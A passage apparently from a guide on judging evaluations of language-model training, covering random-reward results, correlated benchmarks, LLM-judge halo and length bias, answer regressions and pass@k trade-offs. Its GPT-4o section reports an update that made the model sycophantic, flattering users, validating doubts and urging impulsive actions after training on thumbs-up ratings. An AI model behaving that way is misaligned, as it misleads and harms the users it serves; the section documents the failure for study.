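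They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on new problems of the same kind. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made it much worse. They concluded that random rewards help on MATH-500 mainly because the model has memorised its answers. The comparison is suggestive, but novelty is not the only difference between the long arithmetic problems and MATH-500, and these experiments also gave partial credit for close answers.

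Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Mirage or Method*, that random rewards, training on one example and similar shortcuts work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not the test has leaked. They measured how good a model already was by checking whether it solved a problem at least once in several attempts. On one set of logic puzzles with no sign of contamination, random rewards raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 69.2%. On most tasks that were hard for the models, random rewards failed but correct rewards still worked.

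Their results also show that the choice of tests can hide the difference. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all 11 tests in the study. Random rewards raised them on all three mathematics tests but on only four of the eight logic tests. A paper that reported only the mathematics tests would have shown random rewards raising every score.

*Mirage or Method* has a baseline problem too. It reported a score of 40.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%, which is higher than the 57.5% it reported after training with random rewards. The two studies agree closely on the baselines for AMC and AIME 2024, so this objection doesn't affect all the mathematics results. Llama's gain on the logic puzzles is better evidence for the theory, because Llama had already been trained to follow instructions and so was less likely to lose points for formatting.

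The two explanations are compatible if what matters is that the right answer was already likely, whether through memory or skill. GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, limits how far an update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this limit never stops an increase. A token at 0.5 is limited in both directions, at 0.4 and 0.6. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start.

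Shao and colleagues found that after training with random rewards, Qwen wrote its mathematical reasoning as computer code in over 90% of answers, up from 65%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates stayed the same, a rise to 90% would add about 8 points, so this change alone probably doesn't explain the full 21.4-point gain.

The published summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 ICML conference recommends testing new methods on several model families and using training with meaningless rewards as a control. Comparing a method with this control avoids the dispute over the untrained model's score. In the MATH-500 results, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points whether the baseline was 49.4% or 64.3%. The control must run on the same software and settings as the new method, since a bug in the control's training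 would create the same kind of false gain.

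## Metrics that measure the same thing

Even a fair comparison with no shared mistake can look like stronger evidence than it is. If two metrics measure nearly the same thing, a gain on the second adds little evidence beyond a gain on the first, and a table with twelve rows may contain only one or two distinct results. Benchmarks with different questions can depend on the same ability. Scores can also overlap when one LLM judge rates an answer on several criteria, because its overall impression of the answer can determine every score.

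### Correlation and the general factor

Researchers measure how much two benchmarks overlap by calculating the correlation between many models' scores on them. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 if a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other.

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations. Principal component analysis summarises them as follows:

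1. Rescale each benchmark's scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. *K* benchmarks then have a total variance of *K*.
2. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue.
3. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue in this way until there are *K* components.

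The *K* eigenvalues of the correlation matrix add up to *K*, so the first eigenvalue divided by *K* is the share of the variance along the first component. Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

When a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores, researchers call it a general factor. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in batteries of human tests.

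The share is higher for language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Factor analysis is related to principal component analysis and is meant to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each.

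*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve benchmarks, ranging from physics problems to banking workflows, on a leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. Of the leaderboard's 548 entries, 96 had scores on all twelve. (An entry is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.) All 66 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, and the second component's was 0.91. Random data of the same size would rarely produce a first eigenvalue above 1.79 or a second above 1.57, so only the first component exceeded what chance would produce.

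Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other. Krakauer instead gathered scores from technical reports and outside evaluations, and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, though only 19 models had scores on all five.

### Counting the metrics

The effective number of metrics is the number of independent metrics that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. A common formula uses the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ*ₖ*:

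effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ*ₖ*)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ*ₖ*²).

If the metrics are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives *K*²/*K*, or *K*. If they are perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue is *K*, the rest are 0, and the formula gives 1. The correlations give the same number directly, as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*q*), where *q* is the average squared correlation between different metrics.

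For Zhu's twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12, so the numerator, the square of that sum, is 144. The two largest eigenvalues contribute 9.53² + 0.91², or about 91.6, to the denominator. The other ten add up to only 1.56, so the sum of their squares must be between 0.2 and 1.3. The effective number is therefore between 1.55 and 1.57, regardless of how the 1.56 is divided among those ten.

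| Models | Benchmarks | First eigenvalue | Share of variance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 10 | about 7.5 | 75% | about 1.7 |
| 96 | 12 | 9.53 | 79.4% | 1.6 |
| 19 | 5 | 4.50 | 90% | 1.2 |

Smaller dimensions can still be important when the effective number is low. Suppose evaluators add a safety benchmark whose scores are unrelated to those of the other twelve. The effective number rises only from about 1.6 to 1.8, although nobody could have predicted the safety result from the other rows. The formula weights dimensions by how much models differ on them, but users may care a lot about one where models differ little.

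A single index also misses some structure. Zhu predicted each entry's score on four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from its scores on the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and a three-factor version explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but the three-factor version did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees.

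### Why close rivals still split the benchmarks

A strong general factor is compatible with Oh's finding that the better of two top models wins only 54% to 75% of datasets on average, because scores on individual benchmarks still vary around what the factor predicts. In Zhu's results, when the average of the other benchmarks explains 77% of the variance, the typical prediction error is still about 0.47 standard deviations.

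Take two models whose averages differ by two standard deviations, such as a weak old model and a strong new one. If the prediction errors are normal and independent, the stronger model wins any given benchmark more than 99% of the time. If the averages differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, it wins about 60% of the time, because each model's particular strengths matter more than the small difference in general ability.

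The general factor alone would therefore predict that a model beats a much weaker one on every benchmark, so the twelfth row of results adds almost no information to the first. Between close rivals, a gain on every benchmark in a varied set is much more surprising, even if scores on those benchmarks are highly correlated across the whole market.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has weakened since, as developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that.

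The last figure is very weak evidence. With only four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain at least half of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated, because so few points often correlate by chance. One factor still dominates Zhu's snapshot, which is more than two years newer than the supposed peak. But it mixes older and newer models, which strengthens correlations, so it doesn't rule out growing specialisation among models of the same age.

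Removing the effect of release dates better shows how alike models of the same age are. In Krakauer's data, this lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, it lowered the main factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Both studies still found one dominant factor after the adjustment.

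### What correlation across models doesn't show

A method that raises the score on one benchmark won't necessarily raise the scores on others correlated with it, because the correlation may come from a common cause that the method doesn't affect. Among schoolchildren, for example, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but a medicine that makes a child taller won't improve the child's vocabulary.

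Model size is one such cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them. Kearns then removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), and the average correlation fell to 0.48. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Size is therefore a large part of the explanation, but newer training data and better methods can also raise many scores together.

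A method applied to one existing model usually changes neither its size nor its release date. Here are invented scores for four models, and for one of them after extra training in mathematics:

| Model | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 62 |
| D | 80 | 78 |
| C after extra training | 68 | 58 |

Across the four original models, the correlation between mathematics and translation scores is above 0.99. The extra training raises C's mathematics score by 8 points and lowers its translation score by 4. The correlation is still 0.95 when the trained version replaces C, because the large differences between models obscure the trade-off within one of them. Even scores on closely related tests can move in opposite directions, as the mathematics scores of OpenThinker and OpenThinker2 showed.

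After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone produces roughly this result, so it isn't direct evidence of trade-offs. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so the five remainders add up to about zero for every model. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero elsewhere. If five equally variable remainders add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25.

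The signs of the individual correlations are more informative than their average. Two tests of difficult reasoning, competition mathematics and graduate science, remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). School arithmetic and graduate science had a correlation of −0.80. This suggests that models have different strengths and weaknesses beyond the general factor, but the sample has only 19 models, and comparing different companies' models doesn't show how changing one model would affect its scores.

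To learn which scores change together during training, researchers would have to apply many different training methods to the same model, record the change in every score, and correlate the changes. They could then use those correlations to calculate the effective number of independent metrics relevant to judging a new training method. The studies of the general factor compared finished models instead.

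The correlation between chance errors also has to be calculated separately. Two benchmarks with no questions in common can rank models almost identically, yet their errors from the choice of questions are independent. The probability that a useless method gains on every metric depends on the correlation between errors, as "How likely uniform gains are with and without a real improvement" explains. An effective number of 1.6 across models therefore doesn't mean that twelve gains contain only 1.6 independent errors. A team can estimate how the errors from training correlate by repeating the training with different random seeds and correlating the scores across runs.

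### Several criteria, one judge

Scores on different benchmarks usually come from different questions, but scores for correctness, completeness and style can all come from one LLM judge grading the same answers.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied this on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 Arena prompts. They gave four LLM judges a rubric (written scoring criteria) covering correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. On every prompt, each judge compared a model's answer with a reference model's on all five criteria, then gave an overall verdict.

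Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. If every pair had a correlation of 0.93, the effective number of criteria would be 5/(1 + 4 × 0.93²), or about 1.1. A gain on all five criteria would therefore be little more informative than a gain on one.

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores on the criteria. They fitted the equation

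overall verdict = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correctness + *b*₂ × completeness + … + *b*₅ × style + error,

and a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. The part of the variance that neither version could explain was large for most of the judges:

| Judge | Unexplained variance in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
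| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this may come from the judges failing to follow instructions, because the software recorded a tie whenever it couldn't find a verdict in a judge's output. All four judges are also well behind current models. But the figures show that a detailed rubric doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it.

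The published ranking hides the problem. Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into weighted wins and losses, then fits one Elo-style score per model using the same Bradley–Terry method as the Arena. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance, which Feuer and colleagues describe as an illusion of stability.

Averaging hundreds of noisy verdicts is a legitimate way to get a precise score, but precision doesn't show that the judge applied the rubric. When all five criteria rise and fall together across models, almost any weighting of them will reproduce the ranking, including one that ignores four of them.

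### Discriminant validity and the halo effect

A set of scores has discriminant validity if measures of different things are distinguishable. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1950s to check whether, for example, a test of anxiety measures anything that a test of depression doesn't.

One of the checks Feuer and colleagues used compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them. Let *r*(AB) be the average size of the correlations between scores for criterion A on some questions and criterion B on others, and let *r*(AA) and *r*(BB) be the averages within each criterion. The ratio is

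*r*(AB) / √(*r*(AA) × *r*(BB)).

If style scores have an average correlation of 0.60 with one another, correctness scores do too, and the correlation between style and correctness is 0.54, the ratio is 0.90. That is above the usual limit of 0.85, so the scores barely separate the two qualities. If the correlation between style and correctness were 0.30, the ratio would be 0.50, which is below the limit.

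Failing such a check has two possible explanations. One is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores it gives on separate criteria. A judge impressed by an answer's confident style might also rate it as more correct. The other is that the qualities really are correlated. Good writers tend to be good at grammar and argument, and a more capable model tends to write answers that are more correct and more complete.

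If the qualities tend to occur together, a table of uniform gains can show a real improvement in all of them. But if the judge's scores reflect a halo effect, the new system may have improved in only one respect, or may only make a better impression. We can't tell which explanation is right from correlations between the raw scores.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges each score 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on the five criteria of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The audit was pre-registered, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Depending on the judge, the raw correlations between criteria averaged from 0.48 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the essays' existing human scores.

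Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. Residuals are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge gave an essay higher scores than predicted on grammar, argument and every other criterion, the residuals would be correlated across criteria. Sunkavalli used the average of those correlations to measure halo.

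The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. On this evidence, most of the raw correlation came from real differences between essays. Five criteria have an effective number of 1.9 if their correlations are all 0.64, and 3.9 if they are all 0.26. The judges' separate reactions to the five criteria therefore reflected much more than a single overall impression.

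It is less clear whether LLM judges have more of a halo than people. The pre-registered comparison set the judges' 0.26 against 0.15 for trained human raters, but the people had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays as the human raters, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median for LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
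| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli regards the question as open because the measure depends heavily on which raters the statistical model includes. The same people had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model covered only human raters. The average of 0.26 for LLM judges is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a fixed property of those judges.

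The audit doesn't directly contradict Feuer and colleagues, who used different judges, criteria and texts and didn't try to control for the real quality of the answers. Their correlations above 0.93 could reflect a strong halo effect, real differences in quality, or both. Either way, readers can't treat the five scores as five separate results.

### Judges that do tell criteria apart

SummEval contains 1,600 news summaries generated by 16 older systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers gave almost interchangeable scores on the four criteria, while the experts distinguished between the criteria.

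In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the same summaries. The models' scores on different criteria related to one another more like the experts' scores than the crowd's, though neither model grouped the criteria as the experts did.

They also searched the two models for features, which are patterns of internal activity, that were more common for good summaries or for bad ones. They selected these features separately on two halves of the data. The two selections overlapped by an average of 86% in Gemma 3 and 83% in Qwen 3.5 for the same criterion, and by 62% and 40% for different criteria. The models therefore responded differently to different criteria, at least when each criterion had its own prompt, as it did here.

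A model can separate criteria and still score them incorrectly, so a metric can be distinct from the others in a table and still measure the wrong thing. Haldar and colleagues measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For coherence, consistency and relevance, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.64. For fluency, Gemma 3 scored −0.42 and Qwen 3.5 scored −0.11. One likely reason is that the prompt told the models to penalise formatting and capitalisation problems, and the summaries in SummEval are entirely in lowercase.

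### How longer answers can raise every score

Length is an easy cue for a judge to use. A longer answer can cover more of the question, so it may deserve a higher score for completeness. But a judge that treats length as a sign of care or knowledge may also give the answer higher scores for correctness, helpfulness and tone.

Suppose a new training method makes an assistant's answers longer, and extra length adds 0.18 points to every score that a judge gives on a scale from 1 to 5:

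| Criterion | Gain on all answers | Gain on answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| Helpfulness | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Correctness | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Tone | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Clarity | +0.12 | −0.06 |

The published table shows five gains, but two of them become losses when the answers compared are equal in length. The method also makes every answer slower to read and more expensive to produce, which none of the five criteria measures.

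How much current LLM judges favour longer answers is disputed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that found the bias negligible. It also cites a dataset on which a rule based only on length matched the reference labels better than the LLM judge did.

They attribute this to the reference labels, which can be biased towards certain surface features even if the judge isn't. In their tests on five public sets of labels, simple rules based only on surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. The highest figure was for human votes on MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations. People may have voted for form over content, or better answers may have tended to look different. In either case, high agreement with such labels doesn't prove that a judge assesses content.

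### Controlling for length

An evaluator can estimate what the result would be if both systems wrote answers of the same length. Let *p* be the probability that the judge prefers the new system's answer, and let *d* be the difference in length between the two answers. The evaluator fits

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *d*

to all the comparisons, and then sets *d* to zero. Suppose the new system wins 62% of comparisons, which makes the left side 0.49. If the typical length difference accounts for 0.35 of that, then *a* is 0.14, and the win rate at equal length is about 53%.

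Adjusting for length can also remove a real advantage. A proof with all its steps is longer than one with a gap, and a method that teaches a model to fill gaps deserves credit for it. The adjusted win rate is also unreliable if the new system's answers are nearly always much longer, because few comparisons are then between answers of similar length. Researchers who report both the raw and adjusted win rates don't have to decide how much of the extra length was useful.

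Crude controls can create the opposite bias. RewardBench, a test of models that score answers, tried to remove the advantage of length by making the better answer in each pair no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer was then correct for 59.7% of the pairs.

### Scoring each criterion separately

To reduce the halo effect, an evaluator can ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the other scores aren't in the judge's context. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive judges. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. If every pair of criteria has the median correlation, this raises the effective number of criteria from about 3.6 to 4.5 out of five.

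When Feuer and colleagues had judges score each criterion in a separate call, the raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models stayed the same. We would expect a stable ranking if the models really did differ in overall quality, but it could also occur if the judge formed the same general impression in every call.

### Edits that change one quality only

An evaluator can distinguish the halo effect from real correlations between qualities by changing one quality and leaving the others alone. Replacing a correct date in an answer with a wrong one should lower the correctness score and leave the style score unchanged. If the style score also falls, the judge is showing a halo effect. Adding a sentence that repeats an earlier one should not raise any score.

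Chen and colleagues ran a related experiment on a single criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits and measured two things:

- **Invariance:** how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it, such as a change in formatting.
- **Sensitivity:** how often the verdict changes after an edit that should affect it, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins".

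A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity, because it could have perfect invariance and no sensitivity by always giving the same verdict, or the reverse by changing its verdict after any edit. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, so that the judge wasn't tested against another language model's opinion.

Seven judges averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity when the threshold for a changed verdict was set to keep invariance at 0.90 or above. They missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Their sensitivity was 0.12 higher when a claim was changed to cover more cases than when it was made more certain.

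A judge with low sensitivity to a criterion can still show a gain on it if the score it gives depends on something else that improved. The experiment covered only one criterion, so it doesn't measure this halo effect. Evaluators could measure it by applying the same edits to an answer and recording every score in the rubric.

### A second kind of judge

If two judges have different weaknesses, a gain that appears under both is less likely to come from one judge's halo effect or bias toward long answers. However, judges that differ enough are hard to find.

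*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges on 5,003 criterion judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. Like a classifier, a decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, so one might expect it to make different mistakes from an LLM judge that reasons in text.

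The LLM judges mostly made the same mistakes as Jev and the Decider. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. On criteria with several ordered levels, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Part of this could come from label noise, or from a grading convention that the human raters followed but the rubric left out.

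Two automatic judges that both report gains on every criterion may provide only slightly more evidence than one. A program that runs the code or checks the final answer is a better second judge when the task allows it, because style and length don't affect the result.

People can also serve as a different kind of second judge, but their training matters. On SummEval's coherence criterion, the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was 0.02, close to chance, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for the two LLM judges.

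## Costs that the protocol does not measure

A team can use metrics that don't overlap, an accurate judge and a fair baseline, and still publish a table that hides a loss. The team may not measure what got worse, such as the extra three seconds that users of the invented assistant wait for an answer. ("Results missing from the published literature" covers papers that leave out speed and computing cost.) A metric that improved can also hide a loss, because an average can rise while the system gets worse at some of what the average covers.

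### Right answers that turn wrong

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 82% on 1,000 questions:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 80 answers and broke 60. Accuracy reflects only the difference, so an update that fixed 20 answers and broke none would also have gained two points. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks what happens when developers revise a prompt repeatedly, therefore counts recoveries and regressions separately. It also measures churn, the amount of change in either direction. In this update, 14% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

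Churn also affects the strength of the evidence for the gain. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the questions on which the two systems differ. It divides the net gain by the square root of the number of changed answers. With 80 answers fixed and 60 broken, this gives (80 − 60)/√140, or 1.7 standard errors. Fixing 20 answers and breaking none would give 20/√20, or 4.5 standard errors, but the reported scores would be the same 80% and 82%.

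How much the 60 regressions matter depends on the user. Someone who asks a different question every time mostly cares about the 82%. A company that tested the old model on its own forms and built a process around its answers may care a lot about the answers that changed. Regressions can also cluster in one subject. If 100 of the questions concerned tax law, and the update broke 50 of the old model's 85 correct answers and fixed none, accuracy on tax law would fall from 85% to 35% while the published score rose.

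Some regressions are due to luck. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for guessing on multiple-choice tests, where a lucky guess before the update and a wrong answer after it look like forgetting. If each question has four options and the old model's 200 wrong answers were all guesses, it should also have guessed about 67 answers correctly. If guesses before and after the update are independent, as the correction assumes, about 12 of those 67 (18%) would turn wrong by chance. But the questions a model can't answer are often the same before and after an update. If the new model guessed only on questions where the old one had also guessed, about 45 of the 60 regressions would be due to luck.

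Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted regressions in six real updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points across the updates. In the five main comparisons, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% in every case. In an example from another test, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 named the howler monkey. The models always picked the most likely next word, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes, although a tiny shift could still change an answer that was nearly a tie.

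Users can't avoid regressions just by being careful with hard questions. On a multiple-choice test, the old model had usually been less confident about the correct answers that the new model got wrong than about those it kept. In a random pair with one answer of each kind, the one that became wrong had the lower confidence 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which repaired some regressions but lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

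### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

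The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably pushed the model further toward sycophancy. Memory sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

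Before release, the offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". OpenAI also ran an A/B test that compared ratings, preferences and usage, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy.

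None of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. When good evaluation results conflicted with a few testers' impressions, the company relied on the results.

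The missing metric is only part of the explanation. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to help judge it. A model that had learned to please people would do better on both the new reward and the user test, so the test was a poor check on the reward. Testing each change separately also couldn't reveal an effect of combining them.

This is good evidence that favourable results across a broad set of evaluations can coexist with a loss serious enough to make a developer reverse a release. It doesn't document a gain on every metric, because OpenAI published no scores and the word "generally" allows for the possibility that some fell.

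OpenAI had finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the problem, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let problems such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and publish known limitations with each update. A sycophancy test would catch a repeat of this failure, and hands-on testing might catch failures that nobody has thought to measure. The section "Testing for side effects" describes more systematic ways to search for those.

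### One try or many

Another possible loss concerns what a model can do when it gets several attempts. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over the benchmark. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts does. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In practice, evaluators don't know *p*. They generate *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* of those answers includes a correct one:

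pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Here is an invented benchmark with two problems, on which training helps with one and hurts the other:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one try | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one try | 2% | 0% |
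| Average pass@1 | 16% | 40% |
| Average pass@5 | 46% | 50% |
| Average pass@10 | 58% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

A table that reported only pass@1 would show a large gain and omit the loss over many attempts. That loss matters most to people who can check answers automatically, for example by running a program's tests, because they can generate hundreds of attempts and keep one that works. It has almost no effect on someone who asks once and uses the answer.

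*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one try, but the untrained models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but adds no new ones and sometimes narrows the range it can reach.

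They also trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with six algorithms. These are some of the results on 821 held-out competition problems (Omni-MATH) and on MATH-500:

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
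| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

Longer GRPO training kept raising single-try scores and lowering scores at 256 tries, a clear trade-off. But Reinforce++ beat the untrained model in all four columns and on the training problems. In the main comparison, all six algorithms beat the untrained model on MATH-500 at 256 tries. That comparison used the 150-step version of GRPO, so longer training might have produced losses for the other algorithms too. Still, this experiment does not support the general claim that untrained models win given enough tries.

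A low baseline probably also inflates the single-try gains on MATH-500. The untrained model scored 34.5% here, far below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues reported. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave it no worked examples, and it often formatted its answers badly. Formatting failures lower the score much less at 256 tries, because one well-formatted correct answer is enough.

### Did the training add any new ability?

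A model that gets hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@*K*, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model checked the reasoning several times. On five mathematics benchmarks, the paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and found that flawed solutions had inflated the ordinary scores. The results differed between benchmarks, and the paper's theory doesn't guarantee that better reasoning on the training problems carries over to other problems.

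This objection to the mathematics results is fair, but lucky guesses can't explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the untrained model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found similar patterns in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

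A fall in pass@*k* also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, because, like a change in accuracy, it combines the problems gained with the problems lost. In one range of programming problems that Yue and colleagues list individually, the untrained model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, having lost four and gained one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes during training in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

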